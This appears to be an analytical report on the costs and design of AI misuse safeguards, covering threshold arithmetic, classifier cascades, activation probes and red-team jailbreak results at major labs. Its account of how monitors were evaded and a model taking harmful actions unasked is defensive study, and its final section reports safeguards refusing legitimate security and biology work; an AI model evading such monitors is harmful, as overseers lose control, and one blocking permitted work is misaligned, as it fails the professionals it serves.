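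Estimates of *L* vary widely. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide damage per year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the FBI's count of reported losses in 2024, $16.6 billion, as a lower bound. It is about a thirtieth of the central estimate. When triage catches 60 of 100 harmful requests, the top of the targeting range is 28 times the bottom, so a tenfold uncertainty can fit inside it. When triage catches only 20, the range is too narrow, so the developer needs a more precise estimate of the harm and may not be able to get one. For biological misuse, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support a numerical limit.

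The risk from unflagged requests is also uncertain. If a sample shows that it is below 1 in 20,000, a developer whose *eL*/*c* is 15,000 can leave those requests uncovered. If *eL*/*c* is 50,000, the same sample is not enough to decide whether to cover them.

For catastrophic harms, the result can depend almost entirely on the estimate of the harm. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that language models had reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That 1.2-percentage-point increase amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year.

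A developer can use such a forecast without knowing how many harmful requests it receives. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, an epidemic of this size costs $1 trillion. Suppose a safeguard on all requests costs $100 million a year and would prevent half the epidemics that the developer's model would otherwise make possible. The safeguard is worth its cost if the model adds more than 0.02 percentage points to the annual risk, which is a sixtieth of the increase the median expert predicted. It would still be worth its cost even if the forecast were far too high or the model were one of many that contribute to the risk.

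But the same arithmetic can justify a safeguard that hardly works. If this one prevented only 1% of the epidemics, it would be justified once the model added one percentage point to the annual risk, which is still below the median expert's estimate for all models combined. With stakes this high, evidence about *e* matters as much as the forecast. A filter that delays vaccine research may also lead to deaths, and *c* should include them.

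### Decision curve analysis

People who disagree about the size of the harm can still compare safeguards by working out which option is best at each possible threshold. Medical researchers do this with decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 in *Decision curve analysis*. It compares treating everyone, treating no one, and treating the people whom a test or statistical model selects. The measure of success is net benefit, for which Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the formula

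net benefit = true positives ÷ *n* − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

Here *n* is the number of people and *t* is the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which treatment is worthwhile. True positives are treated people who have the disease, and false positives are treated people who don't. The last term is the weight given to a false positive relative to a true positive. For example, a man who would have a biopsy for prostate cancer only if his risk were at least 20% considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because 0.2 ÷ 0.8 is a quarter.

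*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the treatment threshold as the loss from treating a healthy person, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from treating a sick person. For a safeguard, the loss on a harmless request is *c* and the gain on a harmful one is *eL* − *c*. Their sum is *eL*, so the threshold is *c*/(*eL*), the same as in the rule above.

The next table applies the formula to the million requests, again without the cost of triage. It gives net benefit per million requests, so 50 is as good as stopping 50 harmful requests with no false alarms.

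| Threshold, *c*/(*eL*) | No safeguard | Flagged requests only | Every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0 | −40 | −1,904 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0 | 50 | −100 |
| 1 in 15,000 | 0 | 57 | 33 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0 | 59 | 80 |

The flagged group contains 60 true positives and 49,940 false ones. At a threshold of 1 in 5,000, for instance, every 4,999 false positives cancel out one true positive, so the false positives cancel out about 10 of the true ones and leave 50. A developer unsure whether its threshold is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 15,000 can still choose targeting, because targeting is best throughout that range.

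Vickers and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in 2008 with data on 740 men with raised levels of a blood marker for prostate cancer, about a quarter of whom had the disease. Choosing whom to biopsy with a statistical model was better than biopsying everyone once the threshold reached about 10%, and better than biopsying no one up to about 90%. The researchers thought most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%, so the model was useful for nearly all of them. If a test is expensive or unpleasant, the analyst subtracts a "test harm" from its net benefit, which corresponds to the burden of triage.

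Many AI classifiers come with a cut-off that nobody set by weighing how bad each kind of error would be. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) notes that developers typically flag content that scores above 0.5. If the score were a true probability, a 0.5 cut-off would treat a false alarm as just as bad as a missed harmful request. In the benchmark's tests, versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma did best at cut-offs of around 0.1, on a measure that combines sensitivity and precision.

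Even a well-chosen cut-off can mislead if the scores do not match real risks. Vickers and colleagues point out in their 2019 guide that dividing every prediction by 10 leaves the AUC unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk would then be told it was 4%. AI classifiers usually overstate risk instead, because harmful examples are far more common in their training sets than in real traffic. If half the training examples were harmful, a score of 0.5 means that the request looks equally typical of harmful and harmless requests. In traffic where 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the probability that such a request is harmful is also 1 in 10,000. The developer has to convert scores to real risks before comparing them with *c*/(*eL*).

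### Rose's population strategy

Public health has long chosen between broad and targeted measures. In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. In one of his examples, Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all births and therefore 51% of the cases. Mothers aged 40 and over had about 20 times that risk but accounted for only 13% of cases.

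A safeguard limited to the people at highest risk can miss most cases, even when their risk is predicted well. In a British heart disease project that Rose cites, 2% of the men had both known risk factors and early signs of disease. Of these men, 22% had a heart attack within five years, compared with 4% of all the men. A programme limited to them would have missed 88% of the heart attacks.

Rose contrasted this "high-risk" strategy with a population strategy, which lowers everyone's risk a little by changing shared conditions such as diet. He calculated that lowering a whole population's blood pressure by 10 points would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to blood pressure.

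Under the threshold rule, a measure should cover the low-risk group only if the group's risk exceeds *c*/(*eL*), however many cases the group contains. Population measures can meet this condition because many of them cost little per person. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a study of measures against smoking, notes that targeting people at high risk can be more efficient when many cases arise among them.

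Broad measures also have trouble winning support. A measure with large benefits for a population offers little to each person who takes part, which Rose called the prevention paradox. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (2026) adds that targeting is intuitively appealing because it focuses on the people who seem most likely to benefit. Users of an AI service have even less reason to welcome a universal filter, since most of them gain nothing directly from having their harmless requests checked.

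### Universal precautions in hospitals

Hospitals adopted a universal safeguard in the 1980s, when staff feared catching HIV from patients' blood. Someone can carry the virus for years without symptoms, so staff could not reliably tell which patients were infected. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention introduced universal precautions in 1985, according to *Knowledge and Compliance With Universal Precautions Among Nurses* (2026). Staff were to treat every patient's blood and certain other body fluids as potentially infectious.

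The threshold rule was easy to apply here because gloves and careful handling of needles cost little per patient, while an infection could kill. Infections were also common enough to matter, and HIV was only part of the danger. *Universal pandemic precautions* (Weber, Babcock and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate of 17,000 acute hepatitis B infections among health workers in 1983. From 1985 to 2013, the United States recorded 58 confirmed and 150 possible cases of HIV caught at work.

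The risk of both infections has since fallen dramatically. Weber and colleagues credit the precautions together with hepatitis B vaccination, preventive drugs after an exposure, and safer equipment such as needles that cover themselves. Because hospitals used all these measures, it is unclear how much the precautions alone contributed. The combination fits the rule, since hospitals take the cheap precautions with every patient but give the preventive drugs, which cost more and have side effects, only to staff who have been exposed.

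### Suicide-risk scales

The closest precedent for AI triage is a controversy over suicide prevention. Many health services have used questionnaires or clinical judgement to sort patients into low, medium and high risk. *Self-harm* (2022), a guideline from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises staff not to use these questionnaires or categories to predict suicide, or to decide who gets treatment and who can go home. It recommends that hospitals instead offer everyone who arrives after self-harm a referral for a full assessment focused on the person's needs.

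NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) applied this advice to all mental health practitioners in England. It reports that five people in contact with mental health services die by suicide each day in the UK, and that staff had rated four of the five as low or no risk at their last contact.

Whether that figure shows the ratings are worthless depends on how many patients received a low rating. If staff rated 95% of patients as low or no risk, the other 5% accounted for a fifth of the deaths, and their risk was nearly five times that of the rest. That is the same ratio as for a check that flags 5% of requests and catches 20 of 100 harmful ones. Such ratings carry some information, but for a service that relied on them, targeting would be right only within a narrow range. Patients with a high rating may also get more care, which would prevent some deaths and make the ratings look less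 accurate than they were.

Statistical models do better. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025) cites a study in which the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. Across the studies it reviews, however, sensitivity was generally below 50% and precision was very low.

Targeting a safeguard can be worthwhile even when more than 99% of flags are wrong. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an economic analysis of American primary care that calculated how precise a model must be for acting on its flags to be cost-effective. At a false positive rate of 5%, a safety plan with follow-up calls required a precision of 0.07% for suicide deaths. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which uses more resources, required 0.2%. Both figures are thresholds of the *c*/(*eL*)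 kind.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) also criticize the British guidance in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*. They point out that the NICE committee reviewed only two studies, both of which measured how well clinicians predicted repeat self-harm. The committee relied mainly on its own experience when it concluded that the tools do more harm than good. It worried that services would use low scores to deny care, but Seyedsalehi and Fazel found no evidence on whether this happens more often with the tools than without them. Fazel has helped develop such tools. Their criticism weakens the claim that prediction is harmful, but it does not show that it is safe to withhold care because of a low score.

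NICE's recommendation covers everyone who comes to hospital after harming themselves, not the whole population. This group has a much higher risk than average, and staff can identify it without predicting anything. Universal precautions likewise apply wherever staff expect contact with blood. An AI developer could do the same and cover every request that uses a certain tool, or every agent with internet access, rather than trying to guess which will cause harm.

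### The burden on everyone else

A broad measure exposes everyone to its side effects, including the large majority who would never have come to harm without it. *Combating Disease Mongering* (2006) argues that health services accepted Rose's case for broad prevention but forgot his warnings about this. Rose described a World Health Organization trial of the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate. The drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about 1 person in 1,000 each year. He thought removing an unnatural exposure, such as smoking, could be presumed safe, but adding a new protective measure should require good evidence of safety.

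A small error in *c* matters in the same way for an AI safeguard on all traffic. If the developer overlooks a delay or loss of quality that costs users a tenth of a cent per request, the total is $1,000 per million requests. At 100 harmful requests per million, the safeguard has to prevent another $10 of harm per harmful request to make up for it. The same mistake costs $50 per million requests if the safeguard is targeted and reaches only 5% of traffic. Such small losses are hard to detect in tests, just as a trial may be too small to reveal a rare complication.

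Reviewing every request can also use up a budget that would prevent more harm if spent another way. Suppose a developer can pay for a million minutes of human review for the million requests. Reviewers could spend one minute on each request and prevent, say, 20% of the harm, equivalent to stopping 20 of the 100 harmful requests. Or they could spend 20 minutes on each of the 50,000 flagged requests and prevent 80% of the harm from the 60 harmful ones among them, equivalent to stopping 48. If flagging caught only 20 harmful requests, the longer reviews would stop the equivalent of 16, and briefly reviewing every request would be better. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore compare the best uses of the whole budget, since a safeguard can pass the threshold test and still prevent less harm than another use of the same money.

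Wider coverage may also make each check less effective. Reviewers who see one harmful request in 10,000 are likely to pay less attention than those who see one in 833. If their success rate fell from 80% under targeted review to 40% under universal review, they would stop 40 harmful requests instead of 48. Universal review would then prevent less harm, even if it cost nothing.

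## Automated classifiers: cheap screening of everything, costly checks for a few

Human reviewers may lose concentration when harmful requests are rare, a problem classifiers don't have. The main objections to running an accurate classifier on every request are the computing power it uses and its false alarms. A cascade reduces both by screening every request with a simpler classifier and running the accurate one only on the requests that are flagged. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips, describes this kind of two-stage screening at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

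### The arithmetic of a cascade

Let *c*₁ be the cost of the first stage per request, *c*₂ the cost of the second stage, and *f* the share of requests that the first stage passes on. The average cost per request is

*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂.

If the first stage costs 1% as much per request as the second and forwards 5% of requests to it, the two stages together cost 6% as much as running the second stage on every request.

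In the simplest design, the system refuses a request only if both stages flag it. Its sensitivity is then

*s*₁ × *s*₂,

where *s*₁ is the share of harmful requests that the first stage passes on and *s*₂ is the share of those that the second stage catches. The false positive rate is a product of the two stages' rates in the same way.

In the example of a million requests, the first check flagged 50,000, including 60 of the 100 harmful ones. Suppose the second stage catches 90% of those 60 and wrongly flags 1% of the 49,940 harmless requests it receives. The cascade then stops 54 harmful requests and refuses about 500 harmless ones. Refusing everything the first check flagged would stop only six more harmful requests.

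The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms, but the second stage never sees the attacks that the first one misses. Even a perfect second stage could not raise sensitivity above 60% here, so developers set the first threshold low. In one version of Anthropic's system, Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold at which the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data. A lower threshold uses more computing power in the second stage.

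A developer has to measure the second stage on the requests that the first stage passes to it. The harmless requests in that group already look suspicious, so the second stage will probably flag a larger share of them than it would in ordinary traffic. It may also repeat the first stage's mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example in which 5% of cases are positive. The first stage catches 90% of these with a false positive rate of 30%, and the second catches 85% with a false positive rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, the second stage raises precision from 14% to 57%. If the second stage always repeats the first stage's errors, it adds only cost and delay, and precision stays at 14%.

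Independent errors also reduce sensitivity, to 76.5% in this example, because each stage misses some harmful cases that the other would have caught. If the second stage would also have missed every case the first stage missed, sensitivity would be 85%, the same as for the second stage alone. A system can avoid some of this loss by combining the two scores instead of requiring both stages to flag a request.

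### Anthropic's classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's answer. According to Anthropic, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. But it took a lot of computation to run, and further testing found jailbreaks that worked because neither classifier checked the prompt and answer together.

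Cunningham and colleagues developed the replacement in three steps and published it in January 2026. The table compares the intermediate versions and the final system with the previous generation. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

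| System | Computing cost, relative to previous generation | High-risk jailbreaks per million test queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier reads the prompt, then keeps checking the prompt and answer together as the model writes the answer. It was harder to get past than the old pair of classifiers, but it cost 50% more to run because it used a larger model to check the answers.

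In the two-stage cascade, a smaller classifier passed about 10% of traffic to an updated exchange classifier and used about a third as much compute as that classifier. With *c*₂, the exchange classifier's compute, set to 1, the cost formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of this total, which matches the share in the paper. Halving the traffic passed on would have reduced the total by only about 12%, so a much larger saving required a first stage that used less compute.

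In the final system, the probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives a total of about 0.055. This is roughly an eighth of the two-stage cascade's 0.43, which again agrees with the paper's reported eightfold reduction.

The paper highlights a 40-fold reduction in computation relative to the first exchange classifier. Relative to the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. Updating the exchange classifier cut its computation by a factor of three even without a first stage, so the cascade and the probe account for a factor of about 14 in the 40-fold reduction.

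The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But the previous-generation system in the table, whose thresholds the researchers had set for a low refusal rate, refused only 0.073% of real queries, and the fall from that level is about a third. The final system also refused more queries than the two intermediate versions, about 0.05% compared with 0.038% and 0.036%. The probe may be one reason, since on its own it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

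Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break through the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak (one that works across a whole class of harmful requests) that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. This is good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but weak evidence that it is harder to beat than the two-stage cascade. If the final system had the cascade's rate of high-risk jailbreaks and each attempt were independent, testers would still find one or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. At the previous generation's rate, the chance would be about 12%.

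A larger or more skilled effort might also find jailbreaks that the paid testers missed. In the test of the two-stage cascade, no paid tester found a jailbreak that drew nearly fully detailed answers to every question. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

### How the probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, over 20,000 times as many. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) puts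 the difference between a probe and a separate language-model monitor at about a factor of a million.

Training is difficult mainly because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score the answer as it appears. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe to give that opening a 50% chance of being harmful. The researchers instead gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. This weighting lets the probe score the opening as harmless and heavily penalises confident false alarms, which matter because a single flag can stop the rest of an answer.

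They also averaged the score over 16 tokens in training so that one odd word would not cause a flag. In use, the probe keeps a running average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. The best version combined both techniques and read all layers. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a system), about 1.4% of attacks got past it. When the researchers set all classifiers to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations, the probe did better than the smaller separate classifier and almost as well as the larger one.

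The probe also makes different mistakes from a separate classifier. It uses the protected model's own processing of the text, while a separate classifier has to interpret the text for itself. The researchers found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone. It also did better than averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers, which takes more compute.

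The final system therefore combines the two scores when the probe passes an exchange on to the classifier, weighting the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. A strong signal from the probe can still lead to a refusal when the classifier is unsure.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that such monitors can often be harder to bypass than text-only filters because they depend on the model's computation. They can still fail on unfamiliar inputs, such as Google DeepMind's long prompts.

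Separate classifiers can miss the same harmful requests as the model they protect. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught about 5% of 105 harmful requests that the main model had answered. After training on reworded harmful requests, it caught 99% but also flagged 38% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding harmless examples to the training cut those false alarms to about 1%, and the classifier still caught about 90% of the harmful requests. On another set of harmless prompts, however, even the best retrained version flagged 13%, compared with 1.6% before retraining. A developer should therefore test a classifier on requests that the main model answers, where the classifier can make a difference.

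### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a cascade whose first stage looks for sensitive topics rather than attacks. Fast classifiers check all conversations for content related to cybersecurity or to biological and chemical risks. If any of them flags a message, a slower model trained to reason about safety decides which category of threat, if any, the response falls into, and blocks high-risk responses.

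This makes the first stage's task easier because it doesn't have to judge intent. But it passes on all the legitimate work on the topic, so *f* depends on who uses the service. If 20% of a programming service's traffic concerned security, the second stage would have to examine nearly 20% of all traffic, or more, compared with the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe passes on.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) gives error rates for an earlier version of the cybersecurity monitor. OpenAI set the topic classifier to catch at least 90% of content related to cybersecurity. It tested the reasoning monitor on difficult cases, including jailbreaks that a previous version had missed.

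| Reasoning monitor, difficult cases | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

If the topic classifier caught exactly 90% of such cases, the cascade would catch about 70% of the prompts and 80% of the responses. It may well catch a larger share in normal use, because OpenAI chose these cases for their difficulty and because dangerous requests may be easier to recognise as cybersecurity than borderline ones. About three in four of the responses flagged in this test were not high-risk, partly because OpenAI accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous exchanges.

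Testers also spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks of the reasoning monitor and found six that worked on all six test prompts. OpenAI decided not to delay the launch over these, given its other safeguards, and said it would fix them. The result is not directly comparable with Anthropic's because the companies tested different subjects and defined success differently.

In July, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations while it writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that when they suggest harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check. It then blocks the answer or lets it continue, so a false alarm at the first stage only makes the user wait briefly. OpenAI kept this system for GPT-6 Astra and uses it in higher-risk cases.

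Activation classifiers also screen for topic, alongside the older topic classifiers. A flag from either is enough to pass a request on for further checks, so together they miss fewer cases. If each caught 90% and their misses were independent, they would catch 99%, but they would also pass on more harmless traffic. OpenAI similarly trains the model to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests.

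OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. That figure doesn't show how much harm they prevent, because some of the blocked activity is legitimate. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the checks for GPT-6 Astra could interrupt defensive security work and even tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity.

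### More computation for ambiguous requests

A cascade can also let its first stage make the final decision on clear cases of both kinds. In Google DeepMind's version, the system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if it is above an upper one. It asks Gemini 2.5 Flash only about requests in between. The sensitivity is then

*h* + *m* × *s*₂,

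where *h* is the share of harmful requests above the upper threshold, *m* is the share between the thresholds, and *s*₂ is the share of those in between that Flash catches. This saves second-stage checks on obvious attacks, but a harmless request with a very high score gets no second look.

Kramár and colleagues compared these cascades using a weighted average of error rates that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Flash alone had an error of 2.04%, and the probe they selected had 2.64%. A cascade that sent about 8% of requests to Flash had a lower error than either. Sending Flash more than the best share of requests increased the error, presumably because the probe was more reliable than Flash on requests with extreme scores. However, the margins of error were wide, so the evidence that the cascade saves money is stronger than the evidence that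 it is more accurate.

A cascade with a lower error than Flash alone cost about a fiftieth as much to run. This is less than the 8% figure suggests, since running Flash on 8% of requests of equal length would cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all of them. The two figures may come from different thresholds, or the requests sent to Flash may have been shorter than average. The test prompts ranged from short questions to about a million tokens. When lengths vary this much, *f* in the cost formula should be the computing cost of running the second stage on the flagged requests divided by the cost of running it on all requests, which can be very different from the share of requests flagged.

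A single classifier can also vary how much computation it uses. A linear probe considers each activation separately. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) added terms for combinations of two activations, then three, and so on. The classifier starts with the linear probe and adds terms until it is confident, for example when the estimated probability of harm is below 10% or above 90%. The researchers trained one term at a time and kept the earlier ones fixed, so the classifier still works when it stops early.

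Tests of this classifier covered four models with up to 30 billion parameters and used a dataset with many prompts written to evade detection. With all its terms, the classifier was up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe for some models and types of harm. With early stopping, it performed about as well and used only slightly more parameters on average than the linear probe. It needs no second language model, but it uses the average activation over the whole prompt. In Google DeepMind's tests, a linear probe that averaged this way missed 99% of long attacks, and adding more terms may not recover a signal diluted by averaging.

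The range of scores treated as ambiguous has to be chosen carefully. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested a cascade that passes an input on when its score falls within a set margin of the decision threshold. On four of five datasets, widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 changed accuracy very little. On the fifth, which concerned toxic language, the threshold was 0.15 instead of about 0.5. There, the wider margin sent most inputs to the last stage and raised the average delay from 59 to 75 milliseconds, probably because the range reached down to zero, where most harmless inputs score.

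### When to run the best classifier on everything

A cascade costs *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂ per request, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the first and second stages and *f* is the share of requests that the first passes to the second. It stops saving money when that total reaches *c*₂. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second, this happens when two-thirds of requests are passed on. Even below that level, the saving may be too small to justify maintaining two systems. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a cascade that pairs a classifier of 147 million parameters with one of 8 billion. To reach its highest reported quality on a difficult benchmark, the small classifier had to pass on 62% of prompts. If cost is proportional to size, the cascade cost about 64% as much as running the large classifier on everything. Ordinary traffic is probably easier, so a developer should measure the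 share passed on in ordinary traffic before giving up on the cascade.

The more serious reason to drop a cascade is the harm that its first stage misses. Let *b* be the base rate, *S* the sensitivity of the second stage when it runs on everything, and *H* the average harm prevented by stopping one harmful request. Leaving out false alarms, the developer should drop the first stage if

*b* × (*S* − *s*₁ × *s*₂) × *H* > (1 − *f*) × *c*₂ − *c*₁.

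The left side is the additional harm prevented per request, and the right side is the additional computing cost.

The cascade described earlier stopped 54 of the 100 harmful requests in a million. Suppose its second stage costs one cent per request and its first stage costs almost nothing. Running the second stage on the other 950,000 requests would cost $9,500. If it wrongly refused 0.05% of them and each refusal cost the user $2, that would add about $950. If it also caught 90% of the 40 harmful requests that the first stage missed, it would stop 36 more. Running the second stage on every request would then be worthwhile if stopping a harmful request prevented more than about $290 of harm on average.

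If the first stage sent 95 of the 100 harmful requests to the second stage, this threshold would be about $2,300. The threshold is also higher if the harmful requests that the first stage misses are hard for the second stage to detect too. If the second stage catches none of them, running it on every request prevents no additional harm, however large *H* is.

A developer can measure this by running the second stage on a random sample of traffic the first stage let through. In a system like Anthropic's, checking 1% of that traffic would add about a sixth to the cost of running the cascade. The sample shows how many more requests the second stage would flag, and reviewers can check how many of those are harmful. It cannot reveal harm that both stages miss. Anthropic's tests suggest that a good first stage misses little that the second stage would catch. The two-stage cascade had almost the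 same rate of high-risk jailbreaks as the exchange classifier run on all traffic, although the rates are based on only five and two jailbreaks.

Full coverage also makes sense when no first check that uses little compute can identify where harm is likely. GPT-6 Astra can take harmful actions that its user never asked for, so the topic of a request may not indicate the risk. OpenAI therefore runs a separate monitor whenever users have the model use tools, except in one interface where it cannot reason and use tools together. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end most conversations when it detects a serious problem. OpenAI accepts a "significant compute cost" for this coverage. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step in advance, a harmful action can still happen before it intervenes.

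## Overblocking and where to set the boundary

Every classifier in these systems needs a boundary, the score above which a request counts as too risky to answer normally. Because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, no boundary can stop all harmful requests without also blocking some harmless ones. A better classifier reduces the overlap, but the developer still has to decide how many wrongly blocked requests it will accept to stop one harmful request.

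### The cost of a broader boundary

Suppose the check in the example of a million requests blocks everything it flags, and the developer can choose among three boundaries. The broadest stops 60 of the 100 harmful requests, as before. The figures for the other two are also invented.

| Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked, out of 100 | Additional harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one |
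|---|---|---|
| 500 (0.05%) | 20 | 25 |
| 10,000 (1%) | 45 | 380 |
| 50,000 (5%) | 60 | about 2,700 |

For a developer willing to block up to 1,000 harmless requests to stop one harmful one, the 1% boundary is a better choice than the broadest boundary, 5%. Moving from 1% to 5% stops only 15 more harmful requests and blocks 40,000 more harmless ones, or about 2,700 for each. The 5% boundary blocks an average of 833 harmless requests for each harmful one, which is within the developer's limit, but only because the average includes the requests that the 1% boundary already blocks.

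Anthropic deliberately blocks a range of requests that it considers probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier. The threshold rule can justify such a margin. If a wrongful block costs a user $2 and stopping a harmful request prevents $10,000 of harm on average, the developer should block any request with more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of being harmful. That includes a request with a 1 in 1,000 chance, even though it is almost certainly innocent. The margin may also catch disguised harmful requests that the classifier scores too low.

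### Who the blocked users are

The same small percentage of blocked requests can affect many people or few, depending on how the blocks are distributed. Suppose 100,000 people send ten requests each, one million in total. The table shows how many people lose at least one request if requests are blocked at random, and how many are affected if each of them has all ten requests blocked.

| Share of requests blocked | Blocked requests | People affected, random blocks | People affected, all ten requests blocked |
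|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 | about 500 | 50 |
| 1% | 10,000 | about 9,600 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 50,000 | about 40,000 | 5,000 |

In practice, blocks are closer to concentrated than random, because classifiers respond to subject matter and people in the same profession keep asking about the same subjects. Random blocks would slightly annoy many people, whereas concentrated blocks make the service useless to a much smaller group. Even if only 0.05% of a million requests are blocked, a profession that sends 1,000 of them could have half of its requests blocked.

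The block rate also depends on whether it is measured per request or per session. If a session contains 20 requests and blocks fall at random, blocking 0.26% of requests interrupts 5% of sessions, and blocking 5% interrupts 64%. A developer's per-request rate therefore can't be compared directly with its per-session rate.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, as its most capable model for general use. Vetted organisations could use the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. When classifiers flagged a Fable request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system sent it to a less capable fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. It did the same with suspected distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing model.

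In biology and chemistry, Anthropic set the boundary so broadly that most requests in those fields went to Opus. Its earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The company was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced actors might seek help with risky research and models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The virus is used to deliver gene therapies, but the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

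Anthropic allowed some cybersecurity uses but made the safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Across all subjects, more than 95% of sessions in early data had no fallback.

That average meant little for some professions. CovertSwarm, a security testing firm, wrote in its commentary *Claude Fable 5* that "For anyone running security work, that 5% is the job." A 5% average is compatible with a much higher rate for security work. If security work made up 4% of sessions and 90% of those sessions had a fallback, the rate for all other sessions would be only 1.5%.

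Early reports from security researchers are consistent with this. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post, and security researcher Matt Suiche complained that asking for "secure code" triggered the safeguards. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the system had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. These individual accounts from June 2026 can't establish an error rate, but they show that the boundary affected people who defend systems as well as those who test them by attacking.

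The biology safeguards drew similar complaints. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes the overblocking as a running joke and reports that some users' sessions stopped partway through a task. The problem was more serious for professional biologists, and two months after launch Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for their research or for drug development.

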